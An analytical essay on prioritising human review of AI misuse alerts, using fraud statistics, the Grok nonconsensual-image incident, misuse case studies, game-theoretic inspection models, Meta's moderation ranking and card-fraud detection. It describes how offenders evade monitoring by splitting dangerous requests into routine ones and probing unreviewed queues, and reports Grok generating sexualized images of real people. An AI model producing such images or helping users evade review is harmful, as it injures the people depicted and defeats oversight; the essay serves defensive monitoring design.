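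The case for putting common abuse first is stronger than the term "minor misuse" suggests. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for 4,356 of the AI-related complaints and $632 million of the losses, or about $145,000 per complaint.

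These figures don't show how much of the harm involved chatbots. The FBI thinks many victims never realize that AI was involved, which makes the total too low. But its examples include cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, which may come from other tools.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so the group probably scaled up the FBI's numbers instead of measuring AI fraud separately. Even this higher figure is about a fifth of the expected loss from catastrophic outbreaks, estimated earlier at $30 billion a year.

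A category that averages $50 per case can therefore include a few cases that ruin someone, so a sensible ranking would give investment scams their own queue. Scams can also involve other serious crimes. The FBI reports that organized groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labor.

Ranking harms in dollars misses the harm done by sexual images made without consent, unless someone puts a price on it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

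Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual:

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Two AI models classified 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% were sexualized, or 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The estimate for children comes from 101 images in CCDH's sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Other counts broadly agree that the volume was very large. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal attire. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 suggestive or nudifying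 images an hour over one day.

None of these counts measured consent, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. CCDH's definition also included swimwear. But if only one in ten of the images that The New York Times counted lacked consent, that would still be 180,000 images. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

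X needed someone to notice the problem and the authority to change the product more than it needed extra reviewers. Checking 4.4 million images at ten seconds each would have taken 170 people working eight-hour days for the whole nine days. X cut the number significantly on January 8 just by limiting image generation to paying users. A reviewer who opened 100 random images would have found dozens of sexual ones within minutes.

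Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, a guaranteed minimum of review would have revealed the abuse without stopping it. The case shows how much harm common misuse can do, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide a review team's time.

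### Can ordinary requests reveal serious activity?

Another argument for reading low-ranked alerts is that they sometimes lead to serious cases. Anthropic describes a Russian user, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, including German magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude drafted requests for price quotes, wrote specifications for government tenders and looked up suppliers. Anthropic says such activity is hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane".

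A reviewer who read only one of these emails would have had no reason to escalate it. But the user had Claude write briefings for their director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Someone who read the whole account could have understood the operation in a few minutes. The user had also hidden their location to evade Anthropic's ban on use from Russia, a minor violation that the company must see constantly.

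The case supports reading a whole account once something about it looks odd. It doesn't show that spammers or petty fraudsters go on to do worse things, because the mundane requests here were office work, not common abuse. Other cases in the same publication provide better evidence of a link. In one, someone used a reseller service to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and the service's operators logged in through proxies shared with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. In another, a Russian group developing a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

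Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical. We would need to know how many similar accounts were harmless to judge how useful common abuse is as a lead to catastrophic misuse. If one in 100,000 users who hide their location were buying for a weapons program, reviewers spending five minutes on each account would need more than 8,000 hours to find one. Software can follow up the same leads with much less human time by checking whether a suspicious account shares proxies, payment details or devices with accounts the company has already banned.

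### What happens to a queue that nobody reads?

If reviewers never open a queue, offenders can find that out without inside information. They can create several accounts, try a different approach on each and see which accounts survive. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that did something similar with antivirus products. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and, if it had, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

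The Grok case shows how quickly misuse can spread once people see that it works. Users could see each other's requests and the resulting images, and Grok's output rose about fourteenfold in nine days. This evidence is imperfect because Elon Musk also drew attention to the feature by posting an image of himself in a bikini.

The company also loses the information it would need to notice a change. Suppose reviewers measured the fake-review queue a year ago and found an average of $50 of harm per case. If investment scammers have since moved into that queue and raised the average to $5,000, reviewers should go there at once. But the company still ranks the queue using the $50 figure, which it could correct only by reading the alerts it skips because of that ranking.

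X's risk reports to the EU show how easily a company can overlook one of its own services. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

A small random sample can prevent this kind of neglect. Reading 100 alerts a week at three minutes each takes five of the 3,500 hours available to the team in the worked example. If a new scam makes up 3% of the queue, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The sample keeps estimates for common abuse reasonably current, but it won't find catastrophic attempts.

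Allouah and colleagues raise the same issue about new categories of content. A forecasting model with no past cases of a category predicts no work for it, so a planner who trusted the forecast would schedule no reviewers. The researchers argue that new categories should get review hours anyway.

### Why should some checks be random?

Random checks also make it harder for offenders to plan around the reviewers. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which an inspector has limited resources and the other side wants to conceal a violation. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies the idea to an auditor who decides which types of alert to investigate first, while would-be violators respond by changing their methods or giving up.

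*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) uses a simple example with one guard and two equally important targets. If the guard always stands at the first target, an attacker who has watched for a few days will go to the second and succeed every time. If the guard instead picks a target by coin toss each morning, the attacker fails half the time, whichever target he chooses.

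An AI company loses more by missing some alerts than others. Suppose an offender can get help with a weapon in two ways. Asking openly gives the offender 3 units of help and triggers a weapons alert. Splitting the work into routine requests gives only 1 unit, because the answers are less useful, and triggers a low-priority alert. The company has time to read only one kind of alert. If it reads the kind the offender triggers, the offender gets no help. Otherwise, the company's loss equals the help the offender gets.

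Let q be the probability that the company reads the weapons alert. An offender who asks openly can expect 3 × (1 − q) units of help, and one who uses routine requests can expect 1 × q. Whatever q is, the offender will choose the better of the two. The company therefore does best when they are equal:

3 × (1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4

| Company's policy | Help from asking openly | Help from routine requests | What the offender gets |
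|---|---|---|---|
| Always read the weapons alert | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Read the weapons alert three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the offender also randomizes, asking openly a quarter of the time and using routine requests otherwise. If the offender asked openly more often, the company would do better to read only weapons alerts, and the offender would then switch to routine requests.

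The fair coin does worse than strict ranking, so the odds of review have to reflect what is at stake. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) likewise warns that attackers can exploit a defender who chooses purely at random. The company need not keep the odds secret, as long as offenders cannot predict which particular alert a reviewer will open. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) uses a model in which the attacker sees the defender's odds before choosing a target.

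A company should set these odds by how much help the same offender loses by disguising requests as routine, not by comparing a pandemic with a phishing email. A would-be bioterrorist won't switch to phishing just because nobody reads phishing alerts. If disguised requests gave one-thousandth as much help as open ones, the company should read the weapons alert 99.9% of the time. If they gave nearly as much, it should read the two kinds of alert almost equally often.

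The example assumes that reviewers recognize every real case. If they miss 30%, as people did with rare targets in Wolfe's experiment, the best q rises to about 96% and the offender gets 0.975 units, barely less than under strict ranking. Because reviewers miss some open requests, the company can't spare much time for routine ones. Random checks therefore help much less if reviewers are unreliable.

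Reserved reviews are worth more if offenders lose something when caught. Suppose a ban or referral is as bad for the offender as losing 4 units of help, and reviewers recognize every case. Asking openly stops being worthwhile once the company reads at least 43% of weapons alerts, and routine requests stop being worthwhile at 20%. One reviewer can reach both thresholds with time to spare, whereas strict ranking would leave routine requests completely safe for the offender. If the loss is only half a unit, because the offender can simply open another account, the thresholds rise to 86% and 67%, and one reviewer can't reach both. This second case may be closer to reality, since the operator of one reseller platform that Anthropic banned regained access within days.

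Low rates of random checking work best against long operations. If each low-priority alert has a 2% chance of a random check, an operation that raises 40 of them has a 55% chance that a reviewer opens its account at least once. The reviewer then has to read the account's history, because a single alert may look as innocent as one of the Russian buyer's emails. This kind of check misses requests that raise no alert, so the company should use some of its random checks on unflagged accounts.

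### Who can move between queues?

Reviewers' skills limit which queues they can work on, though the examples so far have treated review hours as interchangeable. Allouah and colleagues found this limit at Meta, where outside firms supply reviewers. Each firm can handle only the categories for which its staff have the training, language and cultural knowledge. In the market they studied, one firm could work on only a single category, so any spare hours it had could not be used on others. Security researchers have faced the same limit, and *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) cites earlier work on assigning alerts to analysts with different expertise.

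An AI company can reassign its reviewers mostly in one direction. A biologist can review phishing accounts after a little training, but a fraud reviewer can't judge biology alerts. The company therefore largely chooses between the four policies when it hires. If it employs eight biologists, it can reassign them for a day, but if it has none, its biology alerts won't be reviewed properly however it ranks them.

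In the worked example, about 108 catastrophic alerts a day remain after the ideal second filter, and they take 54 hours to read. If alerts arrive independently, a reserve of 63 hours a day, or roughly eight people's work, would be enough on about 95% of days. That is about an eighth of the whole team's 500 hours.

The company should still set the reserve as a number of hours, based on how many alerts pass the second filter, and revise it when that number changes, rather than fix it at an eighth of all hours. If the company doubled its staff to handle more fraud, a fixed share would double the reserve to 126 hours, while the promising alerts would still take 54. If the second filter got worse and passed 10% of false alerts, about 10,000 would enter the queue, and 63 hours would cover little more than 1% of it.

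The reserve also needs room for sudden increases in alerts, for instance after someone publishes a new jailbreak. Allouah and colleagues compared ways to divide spare hours. One rule gave nearly every category about 60 extra hours, while another gave nearly every category about 28% more hours than forecast. The first rule would give the biology queue 114 hours, enough to handle twice the usual number of alerts. The second would give it only 69. The researchers rejected a third rule, which gave much of the spare time to the smallest category, because it didn't suit Meta's business. It might better suit an AI company, whose smallest queue may be its most dangerous.

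An overflow rule sets out when reserved staff may do other work and when others may help them. Without one, some reserved hours would go unused on most days. When the biologists finish their own queue, they can take fraud cases, preferably short ones. A reviewer can finish a three-minute phishing case before turning to an urgent biology alert, but can't easily interrupt a week-long fraud investigation.

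General reviewers can in turn help the biologists by doing the parts of a biology review that don't require biology. If they summarize the account's history, the biologists need only ten minutes for each alert instead of half an hour. On a day with 216 alerts, twice the usual number, the biologists would then need 36 hours, well within their reserve, and general reviewers would spend another 72. A reviewer without training in biology may leave out a detail that a biologist would have recognized as important, so the biologists should be able to open the full conversation and should sometimes do so for randomly chosen alerts.

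## What does content moderation on social platforms show?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once gave each kind of violation its own classifier and a fixed amount of reviewer time. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain that what people posted kept changing as users invented new wording and ways to evade detection, so a fixed division of hours that suited one month's violations could be wrong for the next. Meta replaced it with a single ranking of posts from every category.

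The company has published much more about its review queues than AI companies have about theirs. In December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers read more than 2 million posts a day, or roughly 130 each. Software removes the clearest violations on its own, and reviewers read the suspicious posts that remain.

### Ranking by views and severity

Meta scores each post by its "integrity value", which measures how much good the company would do by removing it:

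integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta predicts future views from how similar posts by similar users have spread. Severity is a number that depends on the type of violation and is zero for a post that breaks no rule. Nobody knows the true severity before a review, so the ranking uses a prediction that reflects both how bad the violation would be and how likely it is.

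Without the constant, a child abuse post with 50 viewers could rank below a crude joke with a million. Meta does not publish its constant or its severity scores, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Mild viral post | Severe post with few views |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted future views | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Severity, if it breaks the rules | 1 | 1,000 |
| Integrity value without a constant | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
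| Integrity value with a constant of 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,050,000 |
| The same, if the posts are 90% and 10% likely to break the rules | 900,900 | 105,000 |

If both posts certainly break the rules, the severe one is reviewed first once the constant exceeds about 950. If the severe post has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the constant has to be about 9,000. The constant acts partly like a reserve, because it gives severe posts weight however few people see them. It also leaves no reviewer idle on a day without severe posts. But a very large constant would make the ranking almost ignore how many people see a post.

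Meta uses a version of the cμ rule to rank posts for review by how fast their integrity value is changing, rather than by the value itself. A constant term drops out of this calculation because it does not change over time, and Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain how a severe post with few views then keeps its place. Gocmen and colleagues describe Meta's rule as the probability of a violation multiplied by the post's most recent views, with no constant. They report that LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone.

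### Recalibrating scores as reviewers return labels

Meta's classifiers range from machine learning models to simple searches for banned phrases, and a score of 0.8 from one may mean something quite different from a score of 0.8 from another. The company makes the scores comparable by checking them against reviewers' decisions. It sorts each classifier's scores into bands and calculates a multiplier, β, for each band:

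β = sum of (score × severity found) / sum of (score²)

Suppose a hate speech classifier gives ten posts a score of 0.8. Reviewers find that four of them are violations, each with a severity of 5, and six are harmless. β is then (0.8 × 20) / (10 × 0.64), or 2.5. The next post with a score of 0.8 gets a predicted severity of 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, which is the average severity of the ten posts.

Suppose a spam classifier also gives ten posts a score of 0.8, and nine of them are spam with a severity of 1. The system then predicts a severity of only 0.9 for the classifier's next post with that score. The hate speech post goes first, even though the spam classifier is right more than twice as often. If several classifiers flag the same post, the system uses the highest prediction.

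The system updates these multipliers every five minutes. It reduces the weight of older labels each hour and eventually discards them, so a classifier doesn't keep a high rank just because it worked well last month.

Reviewers label only the posts they read, so the accuracy of a low-ranked classifier might never be tested. Meta therefore adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction. The bonus shrinks as labels accumulate, roughly halving when the number of labels quadruples. Computer scientists call this kind of method a bandit algorithm, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

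The bonus helps Meta respond to new kinds of abuse. After the 2021 European Championship final, users posted emojis that are harmless elsewhere as racist comments about Black football players. Retraining a classifier would have taken too long, so Meta wrote a rule that flagged these emojis in discussions of football. The bandit algorithm could then learn from reviewers how useful the rule was, and rank the rule lower once the abuse had subsided.

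Meta tested the method on live traffic for 12 days in August 2021, comparing it with the existing system, which used one general model for every kind of violation. With the same reviewer capacity, the new ranking raised total integrity value by 13%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events, presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the method performs in a crisis, when violations may change fastest.

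Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. At 30 hours of reading a week, that is about 500 people, or 3% of Meta's reviewers. Extra reviewers would mostly read lower-ranked posts, so 3% more staff could hardly produce 13% more value. The estimate therefore probably covers only the markets in the test.

### Sending fewer posts to people when the queue is long

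Platforms often send a post to human reviewers if its score falls between two fixed thresholds, and let software decide the rest. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that the thresholds should depend on how busy the reviewers are. Reviewing a borderline post is worthwhile on a quiet day, but on a busy one it delays the review of other posts.

Their rule starts with the cost of letting software decide. Suppose a post has a 40% chance of being harmful. Leaving a harmful post up costs $100, and removing a harmless one costs $20. The expected cost is $40 for keeping the post and $12 for removing it, so the software should remove it. A perfect reviewer would save that $12. If the platform assigns a $1 delay cost to each similar post already waiting, it should send this post to a reviewer only when no more than 12 are waiting.

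The rule sends reviewers posts where acting on software's best guess is still risky. These are not necessarily the posts most likely to be harmful, because software can remove a post that is 99% likely to be harmful with little risk.

Lykouris and Weng proved that the avoidable loss under their rule grows no faster than roughly the square root of how long posts stay visible. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, that bound rises about tenfold, whereas the loss can rise a hundredfold if the platform leaves every decision to software or sends every post to human reviewers. In a simulation with two invented types of post, reviewer capacity fell by more than three-quarters for a fifth of the time. Avoidable loss stayed close to zero under the new rule and was much higher under rules that ignored the queue. Neither result comes from live use, and both assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

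A second simulation shows how a system can fail to learn about a whole category of posts. One type of post was harmful half the time and stayed visible for a long time. The other type was harmful 95% of the time but stayed visible only a tenth as long. A learning rule with an uncertainty bonus, similar in spirit to Meta's, always sent reviewers to the longer queue, which always held the first type. In 100,000 periods, reviewers read no posts of the second type, so the system never learned that most of them were harmful.

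Lykouris and Weng solved this problem by adding a small queue for posts whose labels would be most informative for the system. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. In the simulation, this was enough for the system to recognize the harmful type early. An uncertainty bonus alone may therefore not be enough, because a post that it places in the regular queue can still go unreviewed indefinitely.

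### Waiting to see which posts spread

The method from Gocmen and colleagues sets a threshold of harm for each reviewer slot. If a post is likely to do less harm than that, its review can wait until it is clearer how far the post will spread.

In practice, this means capping predicted views. Suppose one video has a 2% chance of breaking the rules and will probably get 400 million more views, while another has a 60% chance and will get 5 million. Ranked by chance times views, the first video comes first, with 8 million expected violating views to the second's 3 million. If predicted views are capped at 9.9 million, the first video's score falls to about 200,000 and the second comes first.

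The researchers proved that as a platform grows, the gap in performance per post between the rule and the best possible rule becomes negligible. The proof assumes that the platform knows how likely posts are to spread in each possible way. A real platform can't fully learn this, because it never finds out how many people would have seen the posts it removed.

The simulation used 14,041 YouTube videos, and reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the queue. The capped ranking saved reviewer hours and cut violating views by at least 3.6% compared with the existing methods. A version given each video's true future views did much better, so better predictions could help further. The gain was smaller in a simulation of online advertisements.

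### Planning reviewers' hours

A ranking helps only if reviewers with the right skills are on shift. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Meta uses to test staffing changes by replaying past posts, view counts and reviewers' schedules. Live experiments are difficult because many reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects the others.

In one example, Meta considered moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. This would have increased their assigned work by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, and they had 1,660 hours available. But the average wait would have risen sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds, because a team with almost no spare time takes a long time to catch up when posts arrive in a burst. A team that is busy 99.6% of the time is therefore a poor place to send urgent cases.

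Meta also used the simulator to compare strict ranking with fixed shares. It divided 51 queues into three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable work in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers worked through A, then B, then C. Under fixed shares, they spent 60% of their time on A and C together and 40% on B. Strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the 60:40 split did better.

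This result supports fixed shares less than it seems to. Strict ranking did worse at higher capacity because it put all of B ahead of the valuable work in C. A ranking of A, then C, then B might have done better than both options, although Makhijani and colleagues don't report testing it. The simulation mainly shows how much strict ranking depends on having the right order.

Meta can also prevent neglect by raising a post's priority as it waits. One formula adds the probability that a case is urgent to a score that grows with waiting time. Giving the waiting score more weight means the team misses fewer review deadlines, but urgent cases wait longer. An AI company could use a similar formula so that biology alerts don't go unread while new phishing cases keep arriving.

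The planning method from Allouah and colleagues divides spare hours between categories so that the product of their shares is as large as possible. Suppose two categories have forecasts of 100 and 300 hours, with 80 hours to spare. An even split gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, while a split of 20 and 60 gives 20 × 60 = 1,200, so each category gets 40 hours. If the planner weights each category by its forecast, the split becomes 20 and 60.

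Outside review firms prefer steady work because moving staff between categories requires retraining and different schedules. Allouah and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes from one period to the next. A moderate penalty made the plan steadier, but a large one left some reviewer hours unused. They demonstrated the method on altered Meta data for one large market. The resulting plans show how the hours would be divided, but not how often the extra hours would have covered a real surge.

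### Meta's January 2025 change

In January 2025, Meta decided to concentrate its automated enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on users to report less severe ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* lists terrorism, child exploitation and fraud among the priorities.

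| | January–March 2024 | January–March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that the company did not explain how it calculated the reduction.

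A company can halve its mistakes without becoming more accurate. If it removes 100 posts, ten of them wrongly, and later removes 50, five of them wrongly, it makes half as many mistakes at the same error rate. Since removals of hateful conduct also fell by about half, Meta may have made fewer mistakes largely because it removed less. The comparison is rough because the removal figures are not limited to the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes continued to fall and introduces worldwide data on enforcement precision, which is a better measure of accuracy.

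Meta measures the violations it misses by their prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating posts. The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell from about 0.1% in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.03% a year later. After the January 2025 change, Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation. But on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly to 0.07–0.08% of views and violent content to 0.09%, according to AllMind AI's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*. Meta attributed these increases to more people sharing violating posts in March.

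In its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said violent and graphic content had risen on Facebook because of the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. It responded with further measures, including better guidance on enforcement.

Hate speech is harder to assess because Meta also changed its rules. SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that the changes affected how Meta assesses and reports hate speech, so Meta's figures probably don't show what is really happening. If Meta now allows posts it used to count as violations, the reported prevalence can stay level while users see more of those posts.

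Prevalence is also a poor measure of harm to individuals. If 30 classmates see a cruel post about a teenager, the post adds only 30 views to the total. Prevalence also can't show whether Meta got better at stopping the severe violations it now concentrates on. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook researchers, explains that problems such as child safety violations are too rare to measure this way.

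Doing less about minor violations therefore did a small but measurable amount of harm, and whether it helped with severe ones remains unknown. An AI company would take a bigger risk than Meta did by copying this policy, because Meta could rely on users to report some of the violations its software no longer looked for.

### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience. If predicted views are zero, integrity value becomes the constant multiplied by predicted severity. The constant is the same for every conversation, so only predicted severity affects the order of review. Predicted severity combines the probability of a harm with its size, so it is another form of expected harm. Meta's formula therefore gives an AI company no new way to choose between reviewing a phishing email and a question about a virus.

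Views matter when people publish what a chatbot produces, as people did with Grok's images on X. In private conversations, the closest equivalent to views is what the user does next. A platform can count views, but an AI company can't see a user buying equipment or asking another company's chatbot the next question.

Platforms also learn from the users who see a post, through their reports and comments. Halevy and colleagues give the example of a post that has drawn 15 skeptical or fact-checking comments after 1,000 views, and is therefore more likely to be a hoax. Private messages on social networks are more like chatbot conversations, but someone who receives a threat in one can still report it. When a user asks a chatbot for help making a weapon, no other person is in the conversation to report it. Claude's assessments of its own conversations only partly fill this gap.

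A platform can also limit harm while a post waits for review. Halevy and colleagues describe how social networks show a flagged post to fewer people until someone has checked it. Once a chatbot has given a dangerous answer, the company can't reduce the answer's reach in the same way.

Lykouris and Weng's cost comparison would therefore favor blocking. With the lower estimate of an attacker's chance of success, answering an unfiltered weapons request has an expected cost of about $1,000 (0.0001 × 0.000001 × $10 trillion), while wrongly refusing a student's question might cost a few dollars. Their rule would have software block the answer and send the alert to a person only when very few other alerts were waiting. That makes sense for a post, because removing it ends most of the harm, but a chatbot user whose request is blocked can try again.

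The biggest difference is the shortage of labels. Halevy and colleagues note that hate speech and nudity are relatively common, while child abuse and trafficking are rare enough to leave much less training data. Attempts at catastrophic misuse are rarer still. Suppose an AI company used Meta's calibration on the worked example's weapons classifier, where one alert in 10,500 is real. There would be a 91% chance that the first 1,000 alerts reviewed were all harmless. In that case, the multiplier β would be zero. The uncertainty bonus would also be zero, because Meta's formula bases it partly on how far the labels differ from the predictions, and here they would match exactly. The system would therefore put the weapons alerts at the bottom of the queue.

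A single real case would cause the opposite error and rank the alerts too high. If that case had a severity of 1 million, the average severity over 1,000 alerts would be 1,000, although the long-run average is only about 95. Meta's method works well for violations that reviewers confirm every day. For catastrophic misuse, the company would have to set the severity estimate by judgment and keep a few chance results from overriding it.

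The same shortage makes success hard to measure. For rare, severe violations, Halevy and colleagues describe using the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI alert as a substitute for prevalence. On a social network, a low share means users are finding violations the software missed. At an AI company that gets almost no outside reports about private conversations, the share would be close to 100% even if the software missed nearly every attempt.

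## What do fraud and money-laundering teams show?

Card-fraud investigators get a steady supply of confirmed cases, because they can phone a cardholder and ask whether a purchase was genuine. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how such a team works, based on an industrial partner's system. Software refuses the most obvious frauds before payment. Hand-written rules and a statistical model then score the purchases that went through, and investigators check the cards with the highest scores. If they confirm a fraud, they block the card.

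The larger of the study's two datasets covers nearly 55 million online purchases by European cardholders over ten months. About 0.24% were fraudulent, or roughly 440 of 185,000 purchases a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Investigators who picked 100 purchases at random each day would find a fraud about one day in four.

With a daily limit like this, a fraud-detection method should be judged by how many of its 100 top-ranked cards are fraudulent. The study's main method averaged about 37. Researchers more often report the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine purchase. An idealized model, which learned from correct labels for every recent purchase, scored higher on that measure (0.96 against 0.94) but found only about 30 fraudulent cards per 100. Its higher score came from better ordering of purchases that nobody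 would check. An AI company should likewise compare its classifiers by how many real cases of misuse appear among the alerts its reviewers have time to read.

The percentage of real cases among the top 100 also depends on how many exist. If investigators find 40 fraudulent cards in the top 100 on a day when there are only 50, they score 40%, and the highest possible score is 50%. In the worked example, with ten real attempts a day, even a perfect ranking would score only 10%. Card companies can correct for this a few weeks later, once customers have disputed the frauds that investigators missed, but an AI company can't.

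### Ranking by probability or by amount

A team that wants to prevent losses might rank purchases by the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount. Take three purchases, with invented figures:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| Amount | $20 | $400 | $9,000 |
| Probability × amount | $18 | $120 | $180 |
| Credit left on the card | $3,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
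| Probability × credit left | $2,700 | $1,500 | $20 |

Ranking purchases by their probability of fraud puts A first, but weighting that probability by the amount puts C first. If a team always checked purchases like C, 98% of them would be legitimate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that weighting frauds by amount can produce many false alerts, which investigators may learn to ignore. In this example, C's advantage over A disappears if investigators become so careless that they catch only a tenth of the frauds among purchases like C.

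The purchase amount may also be the wrong number to multiply by, because once a purchase has gone through, blocking the card saves only what the thief could still spend. On that basis A comes first again, because a thief who has spent $20 can still spend $3,000. A chatbot user's first question about a pathogen may be as minor as a $20 purchase, so its priority should depend on what the user could still do.

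### Learning only from the cases people check

Investigators label the cards they check, and the model learns from those labels which cards to send them next. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the resulting selective-labels problem, in which the data for judging a system come from the decisions that someone wants to improve. A new kind of fraud that the model scores low can therefore go unchecked indefinitely, like the neglected posts in Lykouris and Weng's simulation.

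A model can also learn the wrong weights from cases that people do check. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claim its model rates most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim has two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, and the true weight of each in predicting fraud is 1. The model starts with estimates of 2 and 1. The insurer always picks a claim that scores 1 on both characteristics, so 1,000 investigations show only that the two weights add up to 2. They don't correct the initial gap of 1 between the estimates, which should therefore settle near 1.5 and 0.5. The model would then give a claim that scores 0 on the first characteristic and 1 on the second a 62% chance of fraud, when the true figure is 73%.

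Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. In the simulation, the model then learned both weights correctly. But random choice finds less fraud in the short run. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims each day, and one has a 50% chance of fraud while the other nine have a 5% chance each. Always investigating the most suspicious claim finds 0.5 frauds a day on average, while proportional choice finds about 0.29.

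Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect real investigators to ignore requests to check low-risk purchases merely to gather information, since each such check leaves a riskier card unexamined. Random checks may also be less necessary for card fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study of card data in which checking the purchases most likely to be fraudulent also improved the model the most. Confirmed frauds are scarce enough to be valuable examples, and customers' disputes later reveal many of the frauds that nobody checked, a second source of labels that the simulated insurer lacked.

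For catastrophic misuse, random checks would teach a model almost nothing, since real attempts are too rare to turn up in a small sample.

### Using late labels

Card companies get a second set of labels by waiting for disputes. They usually treat a purchase as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. These labels cover nearly every purchase, but they arrive late enough that fraudsters may have changed their methods.

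Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on investigators' recent labels and another on the late ones, then averaged their scores. Checking the cards with the highest average scores found about 37 fraudulent cards per 100, compared with 25 when a single model learned from both sets together. The late labels are so numerous that the investigators' labels have little influence on a model trained on both. Using separate models avoids this problem and takes no extra time from investigators. The averaged models also did better when the researchers joined data from two different months to create an abrupt shift. The share of real frauds among the checked cards fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with the late labels alone.

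A standard statistical correction made fraud detection worse. It gives less weight to the kinds of case that investigators check more often than ordinary purchases, but those are the most suspicious cases. With the correction, a model found about 26 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 32.

Late labels are also wrong when a customer never notices a fraud. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a confirmed fraud as unlabeled instead of innocent, and estimates η, the share of frauds that go unrecorded. If p is the true probability of fraud, the probability of a recorded fraud is (1 − η) × p. A recorded rate of 0.6% could mean that 1% of cases are fraudulent and 40% of those go unrecorded, or that 3% are fraudulent and 80% of those go unrecorded. The method assumes that every fraud is equally likely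 to go unrecorded, which is doubtful when some offenders hide better than others.

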